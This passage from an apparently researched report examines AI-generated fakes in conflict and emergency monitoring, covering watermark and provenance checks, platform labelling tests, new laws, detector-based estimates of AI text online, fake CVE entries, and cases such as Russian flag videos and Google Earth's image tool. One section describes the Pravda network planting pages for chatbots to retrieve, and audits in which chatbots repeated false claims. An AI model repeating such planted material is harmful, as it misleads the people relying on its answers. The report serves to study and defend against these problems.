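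Watermarks and records can also contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, produced images with a valid C2PA record attributing them to a human author and a watermark identifying the same pixels as AI-made. Both checks passed because neither depends on the other. Software can easily check for such a conflict, and a monitor that finds one has good reason to ask a person to investigate.

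### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

In a test described in the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight social platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice inside the description.

Indicator ran larger tests. In its first, published in October 2025, Indicator made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best at 55%. Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

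| Platform | Share labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. These were easy cases, since the companies behind the generators had promised to mark their output and nobody was trying to hide anything. Some failures came from incompatible formats. According to IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, Meta's generator writes its AI notice in a type of photo metadata that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't read. Users can also remove an AI notice by accident. In an earlier test, Indicator found that saving a video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform was enough to remove it.

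A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose a tenth of the pictures in a feed are AI-made, and the platform labels a third of those and no real ones. An unlabelled picture still has a 7% chance of being AI-made. If half of the AI pictures come from generators that add no marks, and the platform labels a third of the other half, the chance rises to 8.5%.

### Unmarked generators and signed cameras

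Many generators add no marks. Developers of open-weight models publish the model itself, so anyone who runs a copy controls how it produces its output. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are hard to enforce on such models. A fabricator can use one of these models, so watermarks will mostly catch careless users of popular commercial tools and probably few carefully planted falsehoods.

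Signing authentic material avoids this gap, because the signature is itself evidence and doesn't depend on forgers' cooperation. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Google have released cameras or phones that can sign pictures when they are taken. Google and Meta plan to have Instagram recognise and label unaltered photographs from the Pixel camera app, according to Jetstream.

A camera in its owner's hands is difficult to protect, as the Nikon case showed. Young and colleagues want manufacturers to keep the signing key in a secure enclave, a part of the chip isolated from the rest of the device. The current standard also grades signers by security level, so a checker could give less weight to images from a weakly protected camera. Even a perfectly protected camera can be used to photograph a fake image on a screen.

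Signing images is easier for satellite operators because they process images in their own data centres, which is close to the arrangement that Young and colleagues consider strongest, and there are few of them to put on a trusted list. If an operator signed every image it released, an analyst with the original file could confirm that it came from the operator and that nobody had edited it since. The signature would have to cover the date and coordinates as well as the pixels. Satellite images often reach social media as screenshots, which would not carry the signature, so the analyst would still need to obtain the original.

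Signed pictures are still very rare. In July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* page, which tracks images its software collects, showed provenance records on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. A monitor that accepted only signed pictures would reject nearly all real ones.

### What the law now requires

Governments have begun to require marks and labels. The main dates are:

| Where | Duty | Start |
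|---|---|---|
| China | Platforms review and label AI content | September 2025 |
| EU | Companies put machine-readable marks on the output of new AI generators | 2 August 2026 |
| EU | The same for generators already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| California | Large AI providers add hidden marks and offer a public checker | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Large platforms keep and show provenance data | January 2027 |
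| California | Makers of new cameras and phones offer to add provenance data | January 2028 |

The European rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act. A later package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, gave existing generators four extra months to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). That period has now ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray.

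The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. It asks AI providers to mark their output, and those who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, to label them. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the section for providers, all of whom had agreed to build a checker. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that robust ways to mark text remain limited, a problem the Commission's guidelines leave open, although cost alone doesn't excuse a company from trying.

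California's AI Transparency Act calls for providers with more than a million monthly users to add marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues, who described the law while legislators were still amending it, say no current method meets that standard. They also worry that a rule taking effect in 2027 could lead platforms to show unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. From the month that rule takes effect, websites that host AI generators may not knowingly offer ones that add no lasting marks. This could reduce the supply of unmarked open-weight models, but it won't affect copies people have already downloaded.

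Compliance has been patchy so far. Indicator and WITNESS found seven companies without a public checker when California's requirement was already in force. It is too early to judge the effect of Europe's December deadline, and neither law will do much about a propagandist who runs an open model at home.

### Where the checks belong in a pipeline

A monitor should read provenance records as soon as it collects a file, and keep the original. If the pipeline shrinks a picture or converts it to another format, it can destroy the record and weaken the watermark before they are checked.

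The result should then be one piece of evidence about an item, not the sole basis for accepting or rejecting it. A test that finds no watermark or provenance record should barely change the assessment. A valid signature from a satellite operator or news agency that the monitor already trusts could replace much of the work of tracing the file's origin. A signature from an unfamiliar phone should carry less weight, and the monitor should confirm the date and place separately. An AI watermark should lower the priority of a supposed eyewitness photograph, unless other sources report the same event. A monitor that tracks AI misuse would instead raise the photograph's priority, since it is looking for such fakes.

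Running every company's checker on every image would be slow and would send each image to several outside firms. A news desk might accept that for public posts, but a human rights group might not for unpublished footage that could identify the person who filmed it.

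## Measurements of generated content in the sources that monitors read

Few of the files a monitor collects still carry a readable mark, so researchers estimate how much generated content already circulates by running detectors over large samples and correcting for the detectors' mistakes.

### Web pages

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5,118,347 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. The pages came from 71 of these copies, dated January 2019 to August 2026. A simple random sample would have contained few pages from the most prominent sites, so the researchers ranked sites by PageRank, split the ranking into six tiers, drew sites from every tier and picked pages at random within each site. They then weighted the results to match the whole archive.

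The researchers tested five detectors on texts of known origin and kept two. They ran an open version of Pangram on every page. They ran Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, only on pages with some English, because it caught just 15% of generated text in other languages.

To measure false positives, the researchers used the 30 copies made before 2022, when hardly anyone published generated text, and counted every flag as a mistake. As a check, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of those old pages, and it flagged two. They had set the open detector's threshold to flag 1% of human text in benchmark collections, but it flagged 4.5% of old English pages and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered by site, which suggests that page templates caused them.

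They then corrected for false positives and misses. For example, if the detector flags 27% of English pages, wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones and catches 72.5% of generated ones, the true share of generated pages is (27 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), or about 33%. The actual model estimates the error rates separately for different kinds of page and accounts for the uncertainty in those rates.

By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It varied a good deal between groups:

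| Pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Best-connected sites | 11.6% |
| Least-connected sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The top tier has about 900 sites, including the Internet Archive and the Financial Times. Universities and national news outlets mostly fall in the next three tiers. The two lowest tiers hold 99% of sites and about 70% of pages, and they account for nearly four-fifths of the increase. The differences between tiers remained after the researchers adjusted for language, page length and type of domain.

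The upward trend is too large for detector errors to explain, but the narrow interval probably overstates the precision. The fitted model implies that Binoculars flagged human and generated text on real web pages at almost the same rate, so the estimate depends mainly on one detector. For pages without English, it depends entirely on that detector, and the researchers measured its catch rate on text from 2023 models. For mixed-language pages, a two-point error in the false positive rate would change the estimated share by almost four points.

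The material a monitor collects could contain much more or much less generated text than this. The study leaves out pages with under 500 characters and most social media, where many monitors look first. It counts everything online at a given date, including old pages, whereas monitors mostly read new ones. Much of the growth is on sites that a conflict monitor would never collect or would drop at the first filter, such as those of a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder, two of the study's examples from the lowest tiers.

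To avoid generated text, though not necessarily false text, the pattern supports giving more weight to well-connected sources, as AuthRank did with documents.

### Newspapers and Reddit

Newspapers are closer to the sources that event databases and incident trackers use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture, for a total of 9.1%. The combined share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, 9.3% at smaller ones, and 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of which were in Spanish. Machine-translating a sample of English articles lowered their AI scores on average, so translation alone probably doesn't explain the 31% figure.

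Articles on conflict and war had a lower rate, 4.3%. This is reassuring for conflict monitors, but the figure is for American papers, and someone monitoring a war abroad would depend more on the local press.

These shares don't measure falsehood, but the newspaper audit includes a small accuracy check. The researchers read 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human, and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. An event database would copy the wrong statistics and dates into its records.

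Human-written articles could still be the larger source of error, because there are so many more of them. If the rates in the two samples held for the whole collection, about 2.1% of all articles would be AI-generated and contain a hallucinated claim, and about 4.5% would be human-written and contain one. Because the sample was small, the second figure could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, and the researchers didn't check mixed articles. On these estimates, a monitor that dropped every article labelled AI-generated would remove about a third of the flawed ones, and most of the articles it dropped would be sound.

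Reddit is the best-studied social platform among these sources, but the evidence is old. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, collected posts and comments from 51 communities between January 2022 and December 2024. To avoid false alarms, they ignored texts under 250 tokens, which left 9 million of the 38 million comments, and counted a text as generated only if their detector was at least 99% confident. Generated text was a marginal share overall, though it reached several percent in some communities in some months. The highest monthly figure for comments was 8.5%, in a forum for teenagers in February 2023. The peak in the main politics forum was 1.3%.

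For each type of community, the peak month for comments was in 2023, not 2024. People may have tired of the novelty, or the detector may have been worse at recognising text from newer models. La Cava and colleagues' method can't distinguish between these explanations. It also excludes short eyewitness comments, the kind of post that systems like Reuters Tracer relied on.

### Vulnerability reports

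Reports of software flaws give a clearer picture of flooding, because somebody can check each one against the code. One of the best records comes from curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). A small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains it. The project used to pay a bounty for confirmed security flaws, and during 2025 people hoping for a payment sent in more and more model-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. In the January 2026 post announcing the end of the bounty, Stenberg wrote that fewer than 5% of reports were real in 2025, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

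Before the project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026, he had tried milder measures. According to LWN, a news site for Linux and free software developers, he added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day, a small-scale version of the Sybil problem. Public shaming helped somewhat.

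Even during the worst period, ignoring everything that came from AI would have been a mistake. *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025) records six reports in one week, of which two were obvious junk and one was a real problem. People had used AI tools to find all three of the flaws then awaiting publication.

Within weeks of the closure, the reports improved. Stenberg described the change in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes his figures from late May:

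| Period | Reports, relative to 2024 | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | about 15% |
| 2025 | about 2 to 2.5 | under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | 4 to 5 (over one a day) | 15–16% |

By these figures, curl received roughly ten genuine reports in all of 2025 and about one a week by spring 2026. Ending the bounty removed the reward for junk, but models became better at finding flaws at about the same time, so it's unclear from curl's figures alone which mattered more. Developers on more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Those projects didn't all cancel a bounty that winter, so better models were probably the main cause.

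Higher precision didn't ease the maintainers' workload. etn.se's *New problem* describes good reports arriving faster than projects can sort them, with the same flaw sometimes reported several days in a row. curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, which cut its recall to almost zero that month. Stenberg said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. From 26 October, the project asked people to file minor flaws in public so that outsiders could help assess them.

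Whether a report counts as true also depends on what the monitor is looking for. In November 2026, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg classifies five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have created the flaw it was meant to fix. Precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for defects of any kind. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had reported a flaw that Stenberg ranks among curl's worst in a long time, and the project shortened its release cycle to fix it.

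Stenberg writes that all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI. An AI detector would now be useless for sorting them, since it would flag reports of dangerous and trivial flaws alike. A working reproducer, a short program that triggers the flaw, does help because a maintainer can run it without trusting the sender. Many AI-written reports now include one.

### The public list of flaws

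Checking is weaker at later stages. Confirmed flaws normally receive a number on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list run by the non-profit MITRE. The US standards agency NIST copies the list into its National Vulnerability Database and adds details such as severity scores. Security teams and threat feeds around the world use both.

In late July 2026, a newly created GitHub page published 55 advisories, and MITRE's CVE list accepted many of them. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog concluded 54 were made up. Several concerned SQLite, a database program built into much other software. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) explains how JFrog checked those. The advisories cited code that did not exist in the versions they named or had nothing to do with the claimed bug. The sample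 attacks did not cause any crashes, and SQLite's own list of flaws did not include any of the claimed bugs. The US National Vulnerability Database had nevertheless marked them critical, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had agreed.

The false entries lasted only days. On the day JFrog published, Coopersmith wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026) that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch. If so, it may also have rejected the one advisory that JFrog thought genuine. Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, said on the SQLite User Forum (2026) that MITRE had never contacted the project. Contacting the developers could have stopped the batch. Nobody has established why the account's owner did it.

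The volume of genuine entries makes such checks harder. NIST reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In April it stopped trying to analyse every entry and now adds details only to those that meet set criteria. It also no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This saves effort but removes a second opinion on severity. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the 2026 total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

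It is uncertain how much of the rise is due to AI, although Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. The 54 entries known to be invented make up about 0.05% of the year's total. This is a minimum, since it counts only one investigated batch. Testing a random sample of entries against the code would give an estimate of the true share. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA set out a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE data.

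### Planted sites and chatbots

Some people publish false pages mainly for software to read. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested in early 2025 that the network might be aimed at language models, which could be trained on the articles or retrieve them in a web search.

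NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this in March 2025. It asked ten chatbots about each of 15 false stories that the network had spread, using a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 answers (12%) linked to Pravda sites.

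For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots. They found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most of the answers that referred to these sites warned that the claims were disputed or unverified. The references appeared mainly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers attributed them to a "data void", a lack of good sources on a subject, and found little evidence of successful manipulation.

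The two studies differ much less on how often chatbots cite the network (12% and 8%) than on how often they repeat its claims (33% and 5%). Much of the second gap probably comes from the questions, because two of NewsGuard's three versions pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. Its 33% is therefore closer to a stress test result than an estimate of what ordinary users see. The academic study's 5% comes from few questions and few chatbots, and different topics could have raised it.

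Neither study compared a chatbot's answers with and without the planted sites, so neither can show that the sites changed the answers. The two explanations are compatible, because a planted page works best where no other pages compete with it, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments.

In NewsGuard's regular audits, which use false news claims from any source, the ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. A pipeline that asks a model to confirm a report would have to let it answer "unknown". The audit rates may not hold for the models that pipelines use now.

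### False articles in event databases

GDELT and ACLED both turn news into lists of events, but they would process a false article differently. Such an article might be an invented report, on a copy of a local newspaper's website, that the army shelled a named town.

GDELT Cloud's *What is Conflict Data?* describes an automated service, still in beta, that builds on the GDELT Project's stream of articles. Its software groups articles into stories and generates an event record from each group. If the stream included the copied site, the software could code the report as shelling by state forces, add the town's coordinates and link the record to the article. It could also group the report with articles from other sites that repeated the story, which would then look like corroboration. A user who opened the link might notice the odd web address, but a program that only counted events would not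 detect it. Because the service uses ACLED's categories, its records look much like ACLED's, even though no ACLED researcher has seen them.

To enter ACLED's data, the report would first have to come from one of ACLED's sources, which number over 3,000 in more than 80 languages, according to *Assessing Challenges*, a November 2025 talk by Hart, ACLED's head of global data collection. It would then go through hand coding and review. ACLED also revises events when better information arrives. The copied site would probably fail at the first step. A false report in a real newspaper on the list would have a much better chance, whether the paper had been fooled, had followed government orders, or had used a model that got the date wrong. Local papers, which ACLED needs for coverage, were also the heaviest users of AI in the American audit.

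Hart named disinformation and political control of the media as central challenges. ACLED responds by building direct relationships with local journalists, aid groups and conflict monitors, which is expensive but provides evidence from outside the press. Hart also said that funding cuts and crackdowns have reduced the number of reliable local sources in some regions, leaving fewer ways to cross-check a story. ACLED has also automated some collection and tagging and adjusted its reviews to publish faster. These changes save researchers time, but may also leave them less time to question an article. ACLED's chief executive, Raleigh (2025), wrote in *As conflict rates soar, misinformation is getting worse* that in over 20 years of collecting conflict data she had never worried more about what the public knows about political violence.

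Neither gave a rate, and both have some interest in stressing the dangers, since Hart described automated datasets as growing competition. No published study appears to have measured what share of the events in GDELT or ACLED rests on fabricated articles, whether AI-made or not. The earlier review of ACLED's labels didn't test whether the events had happened. A proper test would draw several hundred events at random from each database, trace them to the original articles, and look for independent evidence, such as satellite images or hospital records. Comparing the databases would take less work but be less useful, because a false story from an outlet that both use would appear in both.

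## Case reports of fabricated images and video in conflict and emergency monitoring

Nobody has measured how many fabricated events the conflict databases contain, but investigators have described individual fakes in detail, including how they caught them. People reacted to two of these fakes before anyone had checked them.

### A stock market dip and a closed railway

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts posted a picture of black smoke rising beside a building and said it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. One of the accounts, Bloomberg Feed, had a paid verification tick but no connection to the news agency. The Russian state broadcaster RT repeated the claim. The S&P 500 dipped by under 0.2% between 10:06 and 10:09, according to CNN, though other news reports put the fall nearer 0.3%. At about 10:27 the fire department in Arlington, where the Pentagon is located, said there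 had been no explosion.

By CNN's timings, prices had recovered about a quarter of an hour before that statement, so either traders had other reasons to discount the picture or it contributed less to the dip than people assumed. One possible reason was public by then. Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat had pointed out that a fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers, and that nobody else had posted a photograph or a first-hand account. The lack of other posts was the stronger evidence, because a real explosion there would have produced dozens of phone videos within minutes. It would be much weaker evidence in a village under an internet blackout.

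The second fake appeared on social media after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England, late on 3 December 2025. The picture seemed to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, learned of the picture at about 00:30 and stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge. They found no damage, and the line fully reopened at about 02:00. The BBC reported that 32 passenger and freight services ran late.

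A picture that appeared to show a damaged bridge was false, because the bridge was intact, but the evidence that AI made it is weak. A BBC journalist ran the picture through a chatbot, which identified places that might have been altered. Chatbots are unreliable at detecting altered images, so the picture is only suspected to be AI-generated.

Network Rail was probably right to stop the trains, because ninety minutes of delays do far less harm than a train crossing a broken bridge could. A railway can therefore act on reports that are usually wrong, but it could not stop trains every night, and anyone can now make such a picture in seconds. If hoaxes became common, the railway would need a quicker way to check its bridges, such as fixed cameras.

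### Russian videos of captured villages

Analysts map the front line in Ukraine largely from video. According to the Kyiv Independent, their most timely sources are often clips of soldiers, many filmed by drones, that people upload to Telegram and the analysts then geolocate.

Russian units learned to exploit this. From at least September 2025, small groups slipped far ahead of their own lines and raised a flag in front of a drone. *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War*, published by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, says most of these soldiers died soon afterwards. Russian sources then presented the flag as proof that Russia held the village.

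In 2026, Russian sources began using AI to add soldiers to some of their flag videos. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), a report by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), describes the method. Russian sources film a real village, probably with this use in mind, and a video model adds men with a flag. They then mix the result with authentic footage. ISW, a US research group that publishes an interactive map of the fighting, counted at least 35 suspected videos between 1 June and 30 August: eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software rated at least 10 of them as altered, with high confidence.

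Geolocation doesn't catch these fakes because they show a real village with soldiers added. Several Russian bloggers posted a map with the video to make the location easier to match. Analysts had to examine the people instead, who often had visual errors. In one clip, a flag melted into a roof. The makers pan, zoom and cut to keep the soldiers on screen only briefly.

The best-documented case began on 27 July, when the blogger Divgen posted a video of a soldier raising a flag on the edge of Bilyi Kolodyaz, in Kharkiv region. The soldier was implausibly tall and suddenly disappeared from the scene. The Ukrainian site ArmyInform reported the next day that the video was fake, and Russian sources also called it altered. On 30 July, a source that covers Russia's northern forces said their commander had dismissed two officers whose unit had published the fake, the head of a regiment and the head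 of one of its battalions.

Those dismissals suggest that some of the videos were meant for the units' own superiors. ISW thinks certain units may be trying to convince them that they have met Kremlin deadlines. Headquarters that follow the front line through video are also monitoring the conflict, and apparently some Russian ones have been fooled, or at least embarrassed. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) reports that the military analyst Rob Lee said on 5 December that Russia had recently removed another regimental commander, this time near Dobropillia. ISW could not tell whether this was part of a wider clean-up. Neither dismissal has been officially confirmed.

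On 3 July President Putin used a staged meeting with commanders to exaggerate Russia's advance in the town of Kostyantynivka. That day and the next, Russian sources posted at least four suspected fabricated clips of flags there. Putin stressed the town's capture in a call with President Trump on 4 July, according to his aide. No public evidence shows that the videos influenced Trump, and Putin could have made the claim without them.

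The practice continued into the autumn. On 9 November, the Financial Times reported that Russian units were faking the capture of towns (cited in The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine*, 2026). A clip posted on 15 November claimed to show an artillery strike in Druzhkivka, but ISW cited it as AI-doctored (Katola, *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*, 2026). Fake strikes matter to databases such as ACLED, which count strikes as events, whereas fake flag-raisings mostly affect maps of territorial control. Ukrainian military sources told BBC News Ukraine that real infiltration is still the main tactic, and that units turn to AI when they can't get even a small group into a village.

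### Why one flag doesn't move the line

ISW's mapping rules limit how much a flag video can distort its map. The map shows infiltrations on a separate layer from verified advances and Russian-controlled ground, with control defined by US military doctrine. ISW's George Barros describes the layer as a response to Russian forces who feign a rapid advance while barely moving. Even an authentic flag video shows only that someone stood in one place for a few seconds, so under these rules it can be evidence of infiltration but not of control.

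In July 2026 Russia's defence ministry amplified a claim that its forces had taken 2,226 square kilometres in the first half of the year. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), the Institute for the Study of War put the area seized or infiltrated at about 627 square kilometres, and the net gain excluding infiltrations at 81. A map that counted infiltrated ground as captured would have overstated the advance nearly eightfold, even with no AI-generated video involved.

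Figures for September suggest that the fakes had not distorted the maps much by then. Putin claimed that Russia captured 1,301 square kilometres that month. ISW counted 175.54 captured and more than that lost. Slivochny Kapriz, a pro-Russian project in Russia that keeps its own map, put the Russian gain at 177.1. The project has little reason to reject videos that flatter Russia, yet its figure was about a seventh of Putin's. However, the two maps rely on much the same footage, so a fake that fooled one could well fool the other.

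A map can also be wrong without any deception in its sources, in ways that checking videos would not prevent. Someone made an unauthorised edit to ISW's map on the night of 15–16 November 2025, and ISW (2025) says it removed the edit before the next day's work began.

### Google Earth's image generator

Investigators usually check doubtful videos against satellite images. On 30 July 2026, Google made such images easy to fake by adding a "create image" button to the web version of Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place and type a description, and Google's image model Nano Banana 2 would draw the scene over real satellite, aerial or 3D imagery. Google suggested using it to picture property plans or Pompeii before the eruption.

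Henk van Ess, a specialist in online research, told NPR that Google's AI satellite image tool refused none of his requests for fake images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) also used the tool to show Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol flooded. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) created images of missile sites in Iran and craters at an American air base. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) placed a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and invited readers to say which was which.

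Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, a day after launching it. It said that people were sharing screenshots that appeared to break its rules.

Most of these images were demonstrations, and no report of the episode names a monitor that took one as evidence. The episode did reach one monitor, the OECD's tracker of AI incidents, which correctly recorded the images as fakes in *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026). The harm was mostly to trust. The X account OSINTtechnical wrote of "immediate, catastrophic damage to the credibility of satellite imagery", but that was one account's opinion a day or so into an argument, and nobody has measured the loss.

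Jake Godin of Bellingcat made the narrower point that the button only streamlined something people could already do in two steps. It did, however, tie the fake to a real location. Fake satellite pictures often fail because their details don't match real coordinates, but a fake drawn over Google's own imagery would mostly match. CTV News' *Google launches new satellite image AI tool, alarming researchers* quotes van Ess as writing, "It inherits the credibility of the map it was born on." The Ukrainian flag videos also put a false addition on a real background.

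### Could anyone check the watermark?

Google told critics that every generated image carried SynthID, its invisible watermark, and that anyone unsure could ask the Gemini app or use Lens in Google Search. The Federation of American Scientists replied that researchers had "quickly" disproved this. *Online backlash ends in Google rolling back Google Earth AI tool* (2026), by the security company Malwarebytes, also mentions researchers who found that Gemini could not reliably recognise the watermark. Neither source gives the number of images tested or says what had happened to them before testing.

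Google claimed that the watermark was present. Its critics mostly didn't dispute this, but said the public tools don't detect it dependably, which fits the European Broadcasting Union's finding that Google's checker missed a photograph of a screen. It is unclear whether the failures came from the watermark reader or from the chatbot, since Gemini's answers can combine output from both.

Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, reports another objection, from the computer scientist Emily Black of New York University. She says that readers won't notice an invisible mark and that a screenshot loses the original's metadata. Screenshots do lose metadata, but SynthID can survive them because it is in the pixels. A pipeline could check every satellite picture it collects for the mark, which answers the federation's complaint that casual readers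 will never bother to check. It would still miss fakes from generators that add no mark.

### Fakes and missing images in the Iran war

In March 2026, early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, the Tehran Times published what it said were before-and-after satellite pictures of an American radar in Qatar. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) recounts how the German broadcaster DW traced the location to a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture was genuine, but the "after" picture was AI-generated. Separate satellite images showed that an Iranian attack had damaged the base, but not in the way the fake showed.

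A monitor had to reject the fake picture but keep investigating the event, and few automated filters do both. Accepting the picture would have meant recording an attack in the wrong country with the wrong damage, and dismissing the whole story would have meant missing a real attack.

Soar Atlas' *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026) reported in late March that the two big American suppliers, Planet and Vantor, had paused delivery of satellite images of much of the Middle East. The Federation of American Scientists says that Planet acted on a request from the Trump administration. The pause made it hard for analysts to get the independent images they usually use to settle disputes.

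The case of Al Dhafra air base in the United Arab Emirates had the opposite result from the Bahrain case. Iranian media published a picture of a large crater, and many people called it fake. Soar Atlas, an Australian mapping company, compared it with images of the same area from the European supplier Airbus and found the same damage. The company sells access to such maps and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the comparison is easy to repeat. If no European supplier had still been delivering images, people might have kept dismissing the true report as fake.

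Soar Atlas describes a third type, between real and fake. A user uploaded a picture made from a genuine black-and-white Vantor image. Somebody had sharpened and coloured it with AI and replaced Vantor's mark with that of another company, MizarVision. The strike was real, but the software had exaggerated a fire on a ship and removed smoke and rubble. An analyst using that version would identify the strike correctly but misjudge the extent of the damage.

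### Minab and the liar's dividend

On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said around 170 people were killed, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora labelled it AI-generated. Investigators verified that it was authentic. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot and Alimardani, 2026) uses the case to show how the burden of proof fell on the victims.

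Minab is an unusual example of the liar's dividend, a term coined by law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, because the doubters weren't the ones accused of the strike. They were opponents of a government that has long called evidence of its own abuses fabricated. Their distrust was reasonable in general but wrong in this case, and it benefited anyone who didn't want people to look at the graves.

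The liar's dividend doesn't require a fake, or even a good generator. Hong quotes van Ess on an official who can dismiss a genuine photograph of an atrocity as AI-generated: "He needs everyone to know the tool exists." This is why van Ess and others objected so strongly to the feature, which lasted one day.

Rigot and Alimardani also describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man from northern Gaza who was raising money online for food. Bluesky users decided he was an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled, as it often is on cheap blankets. Looking for visual mistakes had exposed the giant soldier at Bilyi Kolodyaz as fake, but here it led people to mistake a real person for an AI creation.

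An accusation of fakery helps a monitor only if people make it more often about fakes than about authentic material. People embarrassed by a photograph will call it fake whether or not it is, so the accusation alone should hardly change the odds. A specific accusation is more useful because an analyst can check it, for example when the critic points to an impossible shadow or an older copy of the picture. A rule that lowers an item's score whenever replies call it fake would be a serious mistake, because any group of accounts could then bury a true report. Reuters Tracer treated replies such as "is this real?" as evidence, so it would have been vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

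Doubt can also lead to deaths more directly. During the June 2025 strikes, many Iranians assumed their government was inventing the danger. AI-generated emergency alerts also circulated among the official ones, so people had to guess whether an evacuation warning was real.

### What investigators check now

Strick advises asking whether a picture supports the claim attached to it. He checks its source, location and date as well as its pixels. The location check was enough to discredit the Tehran Times picture, without proof that AI had drawn the damage.

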